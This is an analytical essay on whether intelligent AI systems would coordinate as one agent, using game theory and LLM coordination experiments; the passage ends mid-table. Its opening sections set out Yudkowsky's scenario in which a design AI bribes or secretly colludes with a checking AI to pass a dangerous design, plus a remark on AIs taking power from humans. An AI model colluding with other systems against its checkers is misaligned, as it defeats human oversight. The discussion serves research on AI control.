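# Would AI Systems Coordinate as a Single Agent? Rationality and the Causes of Coordination Failure

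## The claim that intelligent agents would act as one

A coordination failure is an outcome that every participant ranks below some other outcome they could have reached together. Examples include a war that leaves both countries worse off than a treaty would have, and a fishing fleet that empties the waters it depends on. Many people attribute such failures to human weaknesses such as anger or short-sightedness, and some infer that sufficiently intelligent machines would not fail in this way. Whether they are right matters for AI safety, because companies already run AI agents, software systems that pursue goals with little supervision, in settings where they meet other agents. If advanced agents coordinated perfectly, they would waste no resources fighting each other, but people could no longer count on one AI system to keep another in check.

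The best-known version of the claim is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can solve problems as generally as a person can, or better) would probably kill everyone. In item 34, Yudkowsky considers a world with twenty superintelligences, systems far more capable than any human, each with different goals. He expects them to "cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot join the arrangements these systems would make. In item 35, he writes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent". He argues that using one AI system to check another's work stops working once the systems can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code.

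In Yudkowsky's example, one AI system designs nanosystems (machines on the scale of molecules) and secretly aims to make as many staples as possible. Another checks the designs and secretly aims to make paperclips. The designer doesn't need to know the checker's goal, because it can commit to sharing half the universe with any agent that checks its designs and lets them through. A checker able to verify that commitment may do better by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. For readers who distrust the decision theory behind such commitments, Yudkowsky offers a cruder variant in which the designer hides the code of a new superintelligence in its design, and a superhuman checker can see from the code that this successor will divide the universe between the two of them.

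Allan Dafoe coined the name "Super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the broader view that sufficiently advanced AI will be "extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AIs", according to a note in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses routes from AGI to superintelligence, presents the idea only as a possibility. It suggests that collectives of AGI systems may coordinate well because they can communicate at very high bandwidth and may have closely matched goals, in the extreme case as copies of one base agent. This version relies heavily on matching goals, whereas Yudkowsky's staple-maker and paperclip-maker have no goal in common.

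### The argument in three premises

Behind the claim stands an argument that people seldom write out in full. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A coordination failure costs every participant something.
2. Such failures come from irrationality, or from limits that intelligence removes.
3. Advanced AI systems will lack those limits.

The conclusion is that AI systems will coordinate perfectly. Yudkowsky's own wording is more careful, since it includes a "probably" and applies only above some unstated level of intelligence. But a reader has to believe the premises to get from "very intelligent" to "acts as one".

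Premise 1 is true by definition, but the definition excludes some conflicts. An agent that valued another's ruin for its own sake might not consider a destructive war a loss. There would then be no alternative that both sides preferred, so the war would not count as a coordination failure, however much it destroyed. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton judges such pure spite unlikely but warns that milder spite would make other causes of conflict worse.

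Jonathan Paulson's question *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) prompted direct debate about the other two premises on the forum LessWrong. Adele Lopez answered that sufficiently intelligent AI systems will recognise that coordination gets them more of what they want, and will be intelligent enough to overcome whatever stands in the way. Lopez suggested that they might do so by solving interpretability (working out from a neural network's internals what it will do), using logical decision theory (a family of theories on which an agent takes account of how others reason about its decision procedure) "or something else". The argument relies heavily on that last option, which assumes that enough intelligence can overcome every obstacle to coordination.

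Paulson doubted this and considered four ways AI systems might coordinate. They might merge their utility functions, which score outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. But AI systems seem increasingly likely to have no explicit utility function to merge, which leaves them no better placed than humans. They might read each other's source code. Paulson compared this to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans, and thought it would take far better interpretability than anyone had. They might have similar aims because developers train them similarly, but humans are even more alike and still come into conflict. Or one system might run a copy of another in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, to see what it would do. Paulson expected AI systems to find sandboxing hard for the same reasons people do.

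Wei Dai replied that the lack of explicit utility functions may be temporary. A system that repeatedly improves itself would have reason to adopt a stable representation of its values, which would protect them from drift and manipulation and make coordination easier. Two systems without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise between theirs. Dai thought this would probably take them much less effort than the nearest human equivalent, which might be raising children together. Another participant suggested that two networks could merge even if their values were only implicit in their weights, by having both score each situation and adding the scores. The scores can be added, but the two systems would first have to agree on how much each score counts, which is what they would be bargaining over.

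Daniel Kokotajlo questioned how much the issue matters. The conquistadors conquered large territories while fighting one another, so AI systems might not need much coordination to take power from humans. Paulson accepted the point and said the aim had only been to give the claim of unusually good coordination some scrutiny. According to one answer, which did appeal to evidence about actual systems, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training models on people's ratings of their output) already moves them towards the kind of decision theory Lopez had named. Paulson and Dai differ mainly about which tools AI systems will have and when, and much less about whether a clever agent without those tools would coordinate anyway, a question to which game theory has a clear answer.

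### Why rational agents can fail

In game theory, a game is any situation in which the result for each participant depends on what the others do. A strategy is a participant's full plan of action. A payoff is a number that represents how much a participant likes an outcome, all things considered, so it already includes any concern the participant has for other people or animals. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. It calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the payoff of each possible result by the probability it assigns to that result, then adding these up. A rational agent need not be selfish and may, for example, be working faithfully for a charity.

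Two more terms describe what happens when several such agents interact. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. An outcome is efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse. An equilibrium can be inefficient, and coordination problems arise when it is.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two AI agents, working for different companies, rely on the same web service. Each can limit its requests (cooperate) or flood the service with them (defect), and neither can see the other's choice before making its own. Each cell of the table shows agent A's payoff on the left and agent B's on the right.

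| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is A's best reply either way, and since the table is symmetrical, the same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. It is also the only inefficient outcome of the four, because both agents would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

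Better judgement would not lead A to cooperate. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B cooperates. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3p, and defecting has 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is ahead by 1 + p, which is at least 1 for any p, so A does better by defecting however accurately it predicts B. Understanding that both agents are heading for a bad result would not help either, because A controls only its own row of the table.

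So premise 2 is false where it attributes coordination failure to irrationality. The general point is standard, and *Collective Action Problems*, from a textbook on AI safety, applies it to AI developers and nations as well as to AI systems. Lopez's first step, that intelligent agents will recognise the gains from coordination, also supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Both agents in the table recognise those gains, but they lack a way to write a binding contract, as Clifton says of the two prisoners in the original story.

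The other half of the premise is that intelligence removes the limits responsible for the failure, and here a gap in the calculation favours Yudkowsky. The calculation uses the same p whether A cooperates or defects, which assumes that A's choice has no bearing on B's. That assumption would fail if each agent could read the other's code and make its own action depend on what it found there. Against a B that cooperates exactly when A does, A gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The strongest case for the claim is therefore that advanced AI systems would be playing a different game, because more rationality in the original game would not lead them to cooperate.

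Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, dispute the expectation that scaling up AI systems' capability will make them cooperative, as it made them better at reasoning and coding. They imagine three competing reservation systems in San Francisco that learn to make phantom restaurant bookings for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms respond to the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though every system has done well at its own task. Trivedi and colleagues argue that greater capability can make this worse, since the harder an agent exploits other parties' habits, the more reason those parties have to change them.

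The restaurant story is invented, and the argument is aimed at systems whose developers train them as though the rest of the world were fixed. It has little bearing on agents that learned among other learning agents or that could inspect each other directly. It is still useful as a reply to premise 3, because a system can excel at every task its developers set without acquiring the means to ensure that a deal is kept. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the label "Capabilities aren't Sufficient" for the corresponding doubt, that AGI systems capable enough to get into a very damaging conflict might not be capable enough to avoid it.

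### Three readings of "a single agent"

Even if the premises held, it would still be unclear what they established, because "behave as a single agent" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the group wastes nothing, so the outcome is efficient. It can mean that the group follows one policy, as a single decision-maker would. Or it can mean that the members all have the same goal.

Agents can reach an efficient outcome without sharing a goal. For example, the staple-maker and the paperclip-maker might have 100 tonnes of steel to divide, with each valuing only the steel that goes into its own product. If they agree on 50 tonnes each, the outcome is efficient, because neither can have more unless the other has less. But each would still take all 100 tonnes if it could. If they had fought first, destroyed 20 tonnes and split the rest evenly, both would have been worse off than under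 the peaceful split, and that would have been a coordination failure. A peaceful split of 90 to 10 would not have been a coordination failure, because efficiency does not require fairness.

Efficiency does not guarantee one policy either. If whichever system makes the first offer always gets 70 tonnes, no steel is wasted. But a single owner with a settled preference between staples and paperclips would not let the division depend on which system made the first offer.

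Agents can follow a single policy without sharing a goal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat a group as one agent if doing so successfully predicts the group's behaviour. One of their examples is a common two-part design in reinforcement learning (training by reward). An "actor" chooses actions to get a high score from a "critic", and the critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they act to maximise it, and Jørgensen and colleagues model the pair as a single agent with that goal.

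Yudkowsky's claim, read literally, is about one policy. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to items 34 and 35, also reads it this way, as a worry that AGI systems will cooperate enough to "function as a unitary AGI". But Yudkowsky's warning about checkers requires only that the checker accept one deal that both systems prefer to honest checking, even if their goals always differ. Pointing out that AI systems from rival companies will have rival goals is therefore a poor answer to Yudkowsky, because he already assumed they would. A better answer would have to show that such systems often fail to reach or keep deals that would benefit them both.

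### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies the failures of groups of AI systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. When people want cooperation, a failure among agents with the same goal is miscoordination, and a failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap is conflict. Conflict here means any inefficient outcome among agents with mixed motives, including an exhausted fishery and mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as well as war. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as when sellers in a market keep prices up together. Cooperation failure is impossible between agents with completely opposed goals, because whatever one gains another must lose.

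The distinction between miscoordination and conflict needs a small adjustment, because agents with different goals can also miscoordinate. Drivers who all want to avoid a crash can still crash if some keep left and others keep right, which is miscoordination on anyone's definition. Clifton also uses the word when agents' goals differ and they miss a peaceful equilibrium because each is unsure what the other will do. This wider usage seems better for testing the claim, since the cause is the same uncertainty whether or not the goals match. It excludes mutual defection, because both agents in the table can be certain of what the other will do and have no good equilibrium to miss.

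Collusion differs from miscoordination and conflict because the agents themselves have not failed. The staple-maker and the checker who let a dangerous design pass have coordinated very well, but the people who relied on the check are harmed. The claim that intelligent agents would act as one implies that miscoordination and conflict among AI systems will fade away while collusion becomes easy.

Hammond and colleagues accept only part of this claim. They think it is reasonable to expect less miscoordination as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. If agents want the same thing and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie or deviate. They are less optimistic about conflict, where the agents' objectives work against the outcome people want and greater capability may make matters worse. Even AI systems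 that overcame the cooperation problems humans have might face harder ones of their own, much as adults can stop children fighting and still fight among themselves.

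## Several good outcomes and no way to pick the same one

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems communicate better. This may be the most plausible part of the claim that AI systems would coordinate as a single agent, since it concerns agents that want the same thing. But rationality is not enough even for these agents, because a game can have several equilibria, and being rational doesn't determine what an agent should expect the others to do.

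### The stag hunt

Game theorists usually illustrate the problem with a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters, out of each other's sight, each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. Hunter A's payoff is on the left of each cell.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
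| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A assigns probability q to B hunting stag, Stag has an expected payoff of 4q for A, while Hare yields 3 whatever B does. Stag is therefore rational for A only if q is at least 3/4.

If both hunt stag or both hunt hare, neither gains by switching, so each outcome is an equilibrium. A could try to work out q by imagining B's reasoning, but B's choice depends on B's estimate of A's choice, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B, and so on. An agent that assumes Stag at every level will hunt stag and one that assumes Hare at every level will hunt hare, and neither has made an error in logic.

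John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the advantage of each equilibrium in a 1988 book on choosing between equilibria. Both hunting stag is payoff-dominant because both hunters prefer it to the other equilibrium. Both hunting hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetrical game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either one. Here that action is Hare, which has an expected payoff of 3, compared with 2 for Stag. Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first when the two criteria disagree, but Harsanyi later changed his mind and built a theory on risk dominance. Their work therefore did not settle which criterion rational players should follow.

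Suppose each hunter expects the other to hunt hare, so both hunt hare. Each has predicted the other correctly and chosen the best reply. Both would have preferred a payoff of 4 to the 3 they got, so this is a coordination failure, even though neither made an error of judgement.

Talking beforehand should help. In this table A has no reason to lie about going for the stag, because a hare-hunter gets 3 whatever B does. But Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that this depends on the exact payoffs. If a lone hare-hunter got 3.5, say because no one else was hunting hares, A would want B to chase the stag whatever A planned to do. A would announce "stag" either way, so B would learn nothing from it.

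### Ten meeting places

In the stag hunt, one equilibrium is better than the other, but often the equilibria are equally good. Suppose two agents must meet at one of ten equally good places and cannot talk. Each place gives an equilibrium, since if one agent goes there, the other should too. If nothing distinguishes the places, any argument for going to the third applies equally to the seventh, so the agents can do no better than choose at random, and they meet with probability 1/10. More intelligence does not improve these odds, because there is nothing further to deduce.

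People often do much better than this. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described asking people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone, though not necessarily because of its payoff. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

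A focal point works only if the same option stands out to both agents and each expects the other to choose it. That depends on a shared culture or history, or on similar training. Two very capable agents with different backgrounds could each choose the option that seems obvious to them and still fail to coordinate, because different options seem obvious to each.

### Why one more message may not help

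Agents that communicate can create a focal point by agreeing on a place. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) is the standard warning about how much agreement they might need. The version here keeps Rubinstein's structure but uses the payoffs of the stag hunt.

There is a stag in the forest on half of all days, and only A can see whether there is one. On a day without one, a hunter who chooses stag gets 0. If there is a stag, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Each hunter then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses whether to hunt stag.

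1. If A's computer sent nothing, A knows there is no stag and hunts hare.
2. If B's computer sent nothing, then either there is no stag or A's first message went missing. The first explanation is about 99% likely, so B hunts hare.
3. If A's computer sent one message and got no reply, A knows there is a stag. But either the message went missing, in which case B is at step 2 and hunts hare, or B's confirmation did. The message had to survive before the confirmation could fail, so the first explanation is slightly more likely, at 50.25%. B therefore hunts stag with a probability of at most 49.75%. Stag needs 75%, so A hunts hare.
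4. If B's computer sent one message and heard nothing more, B faces the same two possibilities one step further on. More likely than not, A is at step 3 and hunts hare, so B does too.

The same argument applies at every later step. After fifty messages each way, both hunters know there is a stag, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still hunt hare because they lack common knowledge. Common knowledge requires infinitely many of these levels, and each message adds only one.

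Faster messages make no difference because the model doesn't include time. More reliable messages make the exchange longer, but the first of the two possible failures is still the more likely one. If each message is lost with probability ε, the chance that the first failure occurred is 1/(2 − ε), which stays above one half however small ε becomes. The argument relies on Hare being risk-dominant. If Stag had needed only 40% confidence, A could have hunted stag at step 3, and the chain of reasoning would have stopped there.

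Rubinstein regarded the result as a paradox and doubted that someone who had seen seventeen messages would play safe. In practice, the agents can also avoid the problem by not confirming messages. Suppose A's computer sends one message and B's never replies. If B hunts stag whenever the message arrives, A gets an average of 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 from hunting stag, which is more than the 3 from playing safe. When the message arrives, B can be sure that A is following the plan. They catch the stag on 99% of the days when there is one. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed more generally, also in 1989, that agents can often coordinate with approximate common knowledge, in which each is nearly sure of the fact, nearly sure that the others are nearly sure, and so on.

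The electronic mail game shows that a protocol can give agents a great deal of knowledge about each other and still leave them unable to act on it. This doesn't mean that machines with good communications are bound to fail, but even with the better protocol, ignoring the message and always hunting hare remains an equilibrium.

### Asking "what should we do?"

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed team reasoning as a different solution. The hunters get stuck because each asks "what should I do, given what the other will probably do?" An agent using team reasoning instead asks "what should we do?" It compares the possible pairs of actions, finds the best pair for the group and does its part. In the stag hunt, the best pair is Stag and Stag, so the agent hunts stag.

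The case for counting team reasoning as part of rationality is strongest in a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each press one of two buttons. They get 10 each if both press the first, 1 each if both press the second, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone thinks pressing the first button is the only sensible choice. Yet both pressing the second is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to press it does best to press it too. Defenders of team reasoning conclude that the usual account of rationality is incomplete.

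Whether team reasoning is safe depends on whether the others use it too. Bacharach allowed for group members who don't think of themselves as part of a team, and Sugden made doing one's part conditional on assurance about the others. Suppose each hunter reasons as a team member with probability w and otherwise hunts hare. If the team plan is Stag, the pair gets 8 instead of 6 when both are team reasoners, and 3 instead of 6 when only one is. The expected gain over everyone hunting hare is 2w² − 6w(1 − w), or 8w² − 6w, which is positive only if w is above 3/4. The individual hunter faced the same threshold, so team reasoners know which equilibrium to aim for but need just as much confidence that the other hunter will join them.

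That confidence cannot come from knowing that the other agent is rational in the sense used here, because an agent that only ever asks "what should I do?" also satisfies the definition. Team reasoning seems to be an addition to rationality rather than a refinement of it. A refinement would only narrow the choice among actions that are already best replies. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a team reasoner would cooperate because mutual cooperation gives the two web agents the highest joint payoff, even though defecting is the best reply to anything the other does. Developers could perhaps train AI agents to reason this way, but it would not follow from the agents' intelligence. Team reasoning also wouldn't help agents choose among ten identical meeting places, because all ten plans for meeting are equally good.

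### AI models that choose once

Aharon and colleagues gave such problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which some participants simply picked an answer, some guessed what another person would pick, and some tried to match a partner. They tested more than 20 models in all, and gave seven openly available ones the same questions 90 times each, with the answers in three random orders. They measured how often two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer, adjusting for the number of options.

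The models agreed with each other more than people did when the instruction was just to pick. Their lead narrowed when the aim was to match someone. They stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions. This suggests that much of the models' agreement comes from similar habits, since it was strongest when nobody had asked them to coordinate.

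Longer deliberation did not help the models coordinate, and sometimes made them worse at it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an increasingly elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, although the list was in random order. An instruction to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans pointed every model towards the same source of focal points, and the models then matched or exceeded human performance on both sets of questions.

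Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, reported a harder test. In zero-shot coordination, independently developed agents must work together without having met or agreed on anything. One of the nine games in the study, Cat & Dog, is close to a stag hunt. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can remove the wall for 5 points, which guarantees a total of 5. She can also signal for free by turning on a light or leaving it off, but the two have never agreed what the light means. (Either player can also end the game for a point or less.)

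If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability p, signalling earns 20p − 10 on average. This is more than the safe 5 only when p is above 75%, the same threshold as in the stag hunt. Without an agreed code, p is about 50%, so Alice should remove the wall.

Most of the models gambled. When Grok 4.1 Fast played both roles, the pair scored zero or less in 53 of 100 games and averaged −0.75 points. The GPT-5.2 pair did so in 9% of games and averaged 4.5. In one game between different models, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that either code would be arbitrary, then chose "light on" for cat as the usual reading, but GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that the natural convention was "light on" for dog. Telling models that their partner was a copy of themselves mostly made them gamble more.

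Hayler and colleagues also had models write complete programs for both roles, Alice and Bob, and then paired programs from different models. Pairs from the same program averaged 9.75 points, but mixed pairs averaged −0.51. Many programs put the options in order, often in an attempt to sort them alphabetically, but the order varied. Some placed "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matched "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order would also fail between agents working in different languages, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

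Models did not always choose the same option even when one was uniquely best. In another game, one lever had a payoff of 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and a big red arrow pointed to a different lever. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the higher payoff, Claude Opus 4.5's programs followed the arrow in all six runs, and other models switched between the two. A focal point can therefore hinder coordination if some agents follow it and others follow the payoffs.

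Larger and newer models did not consistently do better. Some small models, such as Qwen3-14B, found the safe strategy in Cat & Dog, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in none of 100 trials at low reasoning effort and in 74% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in 11% of trials at high effort, compared with about three-quarters for the older GPT-5.2. More thinking can help a model notice that no convention exists, but it can also lead the model to invent one and assume that its partner will do the same.

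A short written rule worked better. The researchers told every agent to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention, and all sixteen pairings of four models then scored exactly 5 in every game of Cat & Dog, though each pairing played only five games. But in a ten-round version, where agents have time to establish a code, the rule lowered GPT-5.2's average score when playing with itself from 83 points to 50, because the model kept giving up points for the safe option. Developers would also have to adopt the same rule before their agents met, which is itself a coordination problem, although one they can solve by talking.

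### A financial panic

The same difficulty could matter in finance. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, presented at the Bank for International Settlements in December 2025) studied AI investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. When investors leave, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, and those who stay bear the cost. Each investor therefore has more reason to leave if others are leaving.

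In the May 2026 version of the paper, Anand and colleagues describe a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can choose whether to stay or leave. Leaving pays 1. Staying pays more the stronger the economy is, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a strength of 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if everyone else stays, but only about 0.79 if the other 29 leave. "All stay" and "all leave" are both equilibria at any strength between about 0.5 and 0.77. Below that range everyone should leave, and above it everyone should stay.

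Outside the middle range, investors run by the language model DeepSeek R1 all made the choice that theory predicts. Inside it, some left and some stayed, even though all were instances of the same model with the same instructions and the researchers had set its output randomness to the minimum. Anand and colleagues used the model's written reasoning to trace the split to different expectations about the other investors. This is probably the closest experimental match to the theoretical point, because each choice was sensible given the expectation behind it and the group still failed to settle on either equilibrium.

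Simpler investors, which learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds, did coordinate. They switched together from leaving to staying at the point where staying becomes the better reply to investors who choose at random, so they converged on the risk-dominant equilibrium. But when the researchers added a chance that the fund would default, these investors left far too often, even when the economy was so strong that staying was best whatever the others did.

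The language-model investors coordinated much better when each received a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the economy's strength instead of the true value. In theory this leaves only one equilibrium, for reasons much like those in the electronic mail game. An investor with a very low estimate leaves whatever the others do. One with a slightly higher estimate expects some others to leave, so leaves too, and the same reasoning then applies to higher estimates. A matching argument for staying starts from very high estimates and works down. The two arguments meet at a cutoff, about 0.57 with these numbers, and the AI investors' behaviour came close to it. This was inefficient between 0.5 and 0.57, where they would mostly leave together although all of them would have done better by staying.

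### Conventions that form over time

Agents that interact repeatedly do much better. In a 2025 study by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, populations of language-model agents played a naming game. In each round, two agents paired at random each chose a name from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. The agents could remember only their own recent rounds, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger group, but whole populations still settled on a single name.

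De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, took this to larger groups, in work that appeared in the journal *Science Advances* in 2026. Each agent started with one of two meaningless opinions. One at a time, agents saw everyone else's current opinion and chose again, with no reward for agreeing and no instruction to do so. For nearly all of the ten models tested, a single formula described the result:

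P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here P is the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion, and m is the share of the group holding it minus the share holding the other. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force, and it measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, an agent choosing again picks that opinion about 69% of the time, and the majority grows. If β is 0.5, the agent picks it about 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks. A majority can grow only if β is above 1, and a large group needs a higher value still to reach full agreement.

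In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues put the largest group that could reliably agree at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence for the largest groups is thin, because only one run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents went into the timing results, and the estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could go beyond 1,000 was based on how strongly its agents followed the majority. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributed the limit to perception, since agents recognised a three-to-one majority in groups of any size but had trouble detecting a slight one in a large group. If so, giving agents a running count of choices might raise the limit considerably.

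These successes are compatible with the failures in one-shot games because the agents could see or remember what others had chosen, and a small accidental lead became a focal point. Hayler and colleagues found the same contrast within a single model. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in more than half of its one-shot games of Cat & Dog but averaged 96 points out of 100 in the ten-round version. Coordination may be harder for agents from different developers. When Hayler and colleagues paired programs written by different models in the ten-round game, the programs averaged only 25 points, half of what they could have earned by playing safe every round.

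Groups can also settle on bad conventions. Ashery and colleagues found that populations could develop a strong preference for one name even when individual agents had none, and that a committed minority could move the whole group to a different name. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that individually well-behaved agents could end up in "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". An agent that follows the majority would have no reason to be the first to switch from Hare to Stag, but neither experiment tested whether a population that had settled on Hare would switch, because every option in them was as good as any other.

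## Choices that are best for each and worse for all

A group stuck on hunting hare could escape if its members became confident enough that the others would hunt stag. In a social dilemma such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, confidence that the others will cooperate may not help, because when each agent makes the choice that is best for itself, all of them end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. This problem arises in groups of any size and tends to get harder to solve as the group grows.

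### A shared pot

Economists study the many-player case with the public goods game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) based an experiment on a version with seven AI agents. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot then grows by 60%, and every agent gets an equal share, however much it contributed. If all seven contribute everything, the pot grows from 140 tokens to 224 and each agent ends with 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

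Seven agents start with 20 tokens each. Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, which are split equally among the seven, so the contributor gets back about 0.23 and loses about 0.77, however much the others give. If the other six contribute everything, an agent ends with 32 tokens by contributing everything and about 47 by contributing nothing. If the other six contribute nothing, it ends with about 5 by contributing everything and 20 by contributing nothing. If all seven calculate this correctly and maximize their own tokens, they contribute nothing and each ends with 20, rather than the 32 each would have if all contributed everything.

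The contributor's return shrinks as the group grows. Each token contributed returns 0.80 to the contributor in a group of two and only 0.016 in a group of a hundred, although full cooperation would still raise everyone from 20 to 32 tokens.

Concern for others can solve this problem, but better reasoning cannot. In the group of seven, each contributed token gives the other six agents about 1.37 tokens in total. An agent that valued other agents' tokens at more than 56% of its own would therefore contribute even if the others promised nothing. Its payoffs, counting everything it values, would no longer be those of a social dilemma.

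Agents can also ruin a resource by taking too much from it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which, for example, four agents share a stock of 16 units and each takes either 2 or 4 in the first round. If all take 2, the stock grows back completely, and each agent collects 40 units over twenty rounds. If one agent takes 4 once while the others carry on as before, it gains 2 units immediately and loses only about 0.7 later because the stock is lower. The other three also lose about 0.7 each, so the group is worse off. If all four take 4 in the first round, the stock is gone for good and each agent ends up with only 4 units.

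### Alexander's fish farms

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is probably the best-known popular account of such traps. Moloch is a god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice children. Alexander, following a poem by Allen Ginsberg, uses the name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates the result. He argues that incentives keep it going, even if nobody involved is stupid or wicked.

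One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when they all pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches the filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Switching off saves a farmer $300 and loses him only $1, so each has a reason to do it, though they can all foresee that they will end up earning nothing and none can prevent it alone.

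Alexander's general pattern extends the game-theoretic one to cases where no one needs to reason. When agents compete for something, those who sacrifice another value to get more of it do well, and those who refuse fall behind or disappear. This process also threatens concern for others as a solution, because generous agents may lose out to selfish ones.

Willis and colleagues simulated a mild form of this pressure. They instructed three language models to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies for shared-resource games. A simulated population of 512 users then chose among the models and attitudes, tending to copy users whose agents had earned more. When the agents played in larger groups, the population moved towards mostly selfish strategies and low total payoffs. These users couldn't make agreements, so the result describes what happens without institutions.

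Alexander did not expect competitors to escape these traps by reasoning. He listed coordination, for example through governments, as one of the things that limit the traps, and his long-term hope was a superintelligence with human values that would stand above the competition. His view is close to the opposite of the inference under test, because in his view a single decision-maker could end the traps, but being caught in a trap does not give competitors a way to become a single decision-maker.

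### Almost the same goal

In the game with seven agents, it was enough for each to care about the others roughly half as much as about itself. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a case in which far closer agreement is not enough. Two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the service is only as good as the weaker part. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if the agents tied.

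| Both agents choose | Each gets | An agent that drops one level gets | The other then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | – | – |

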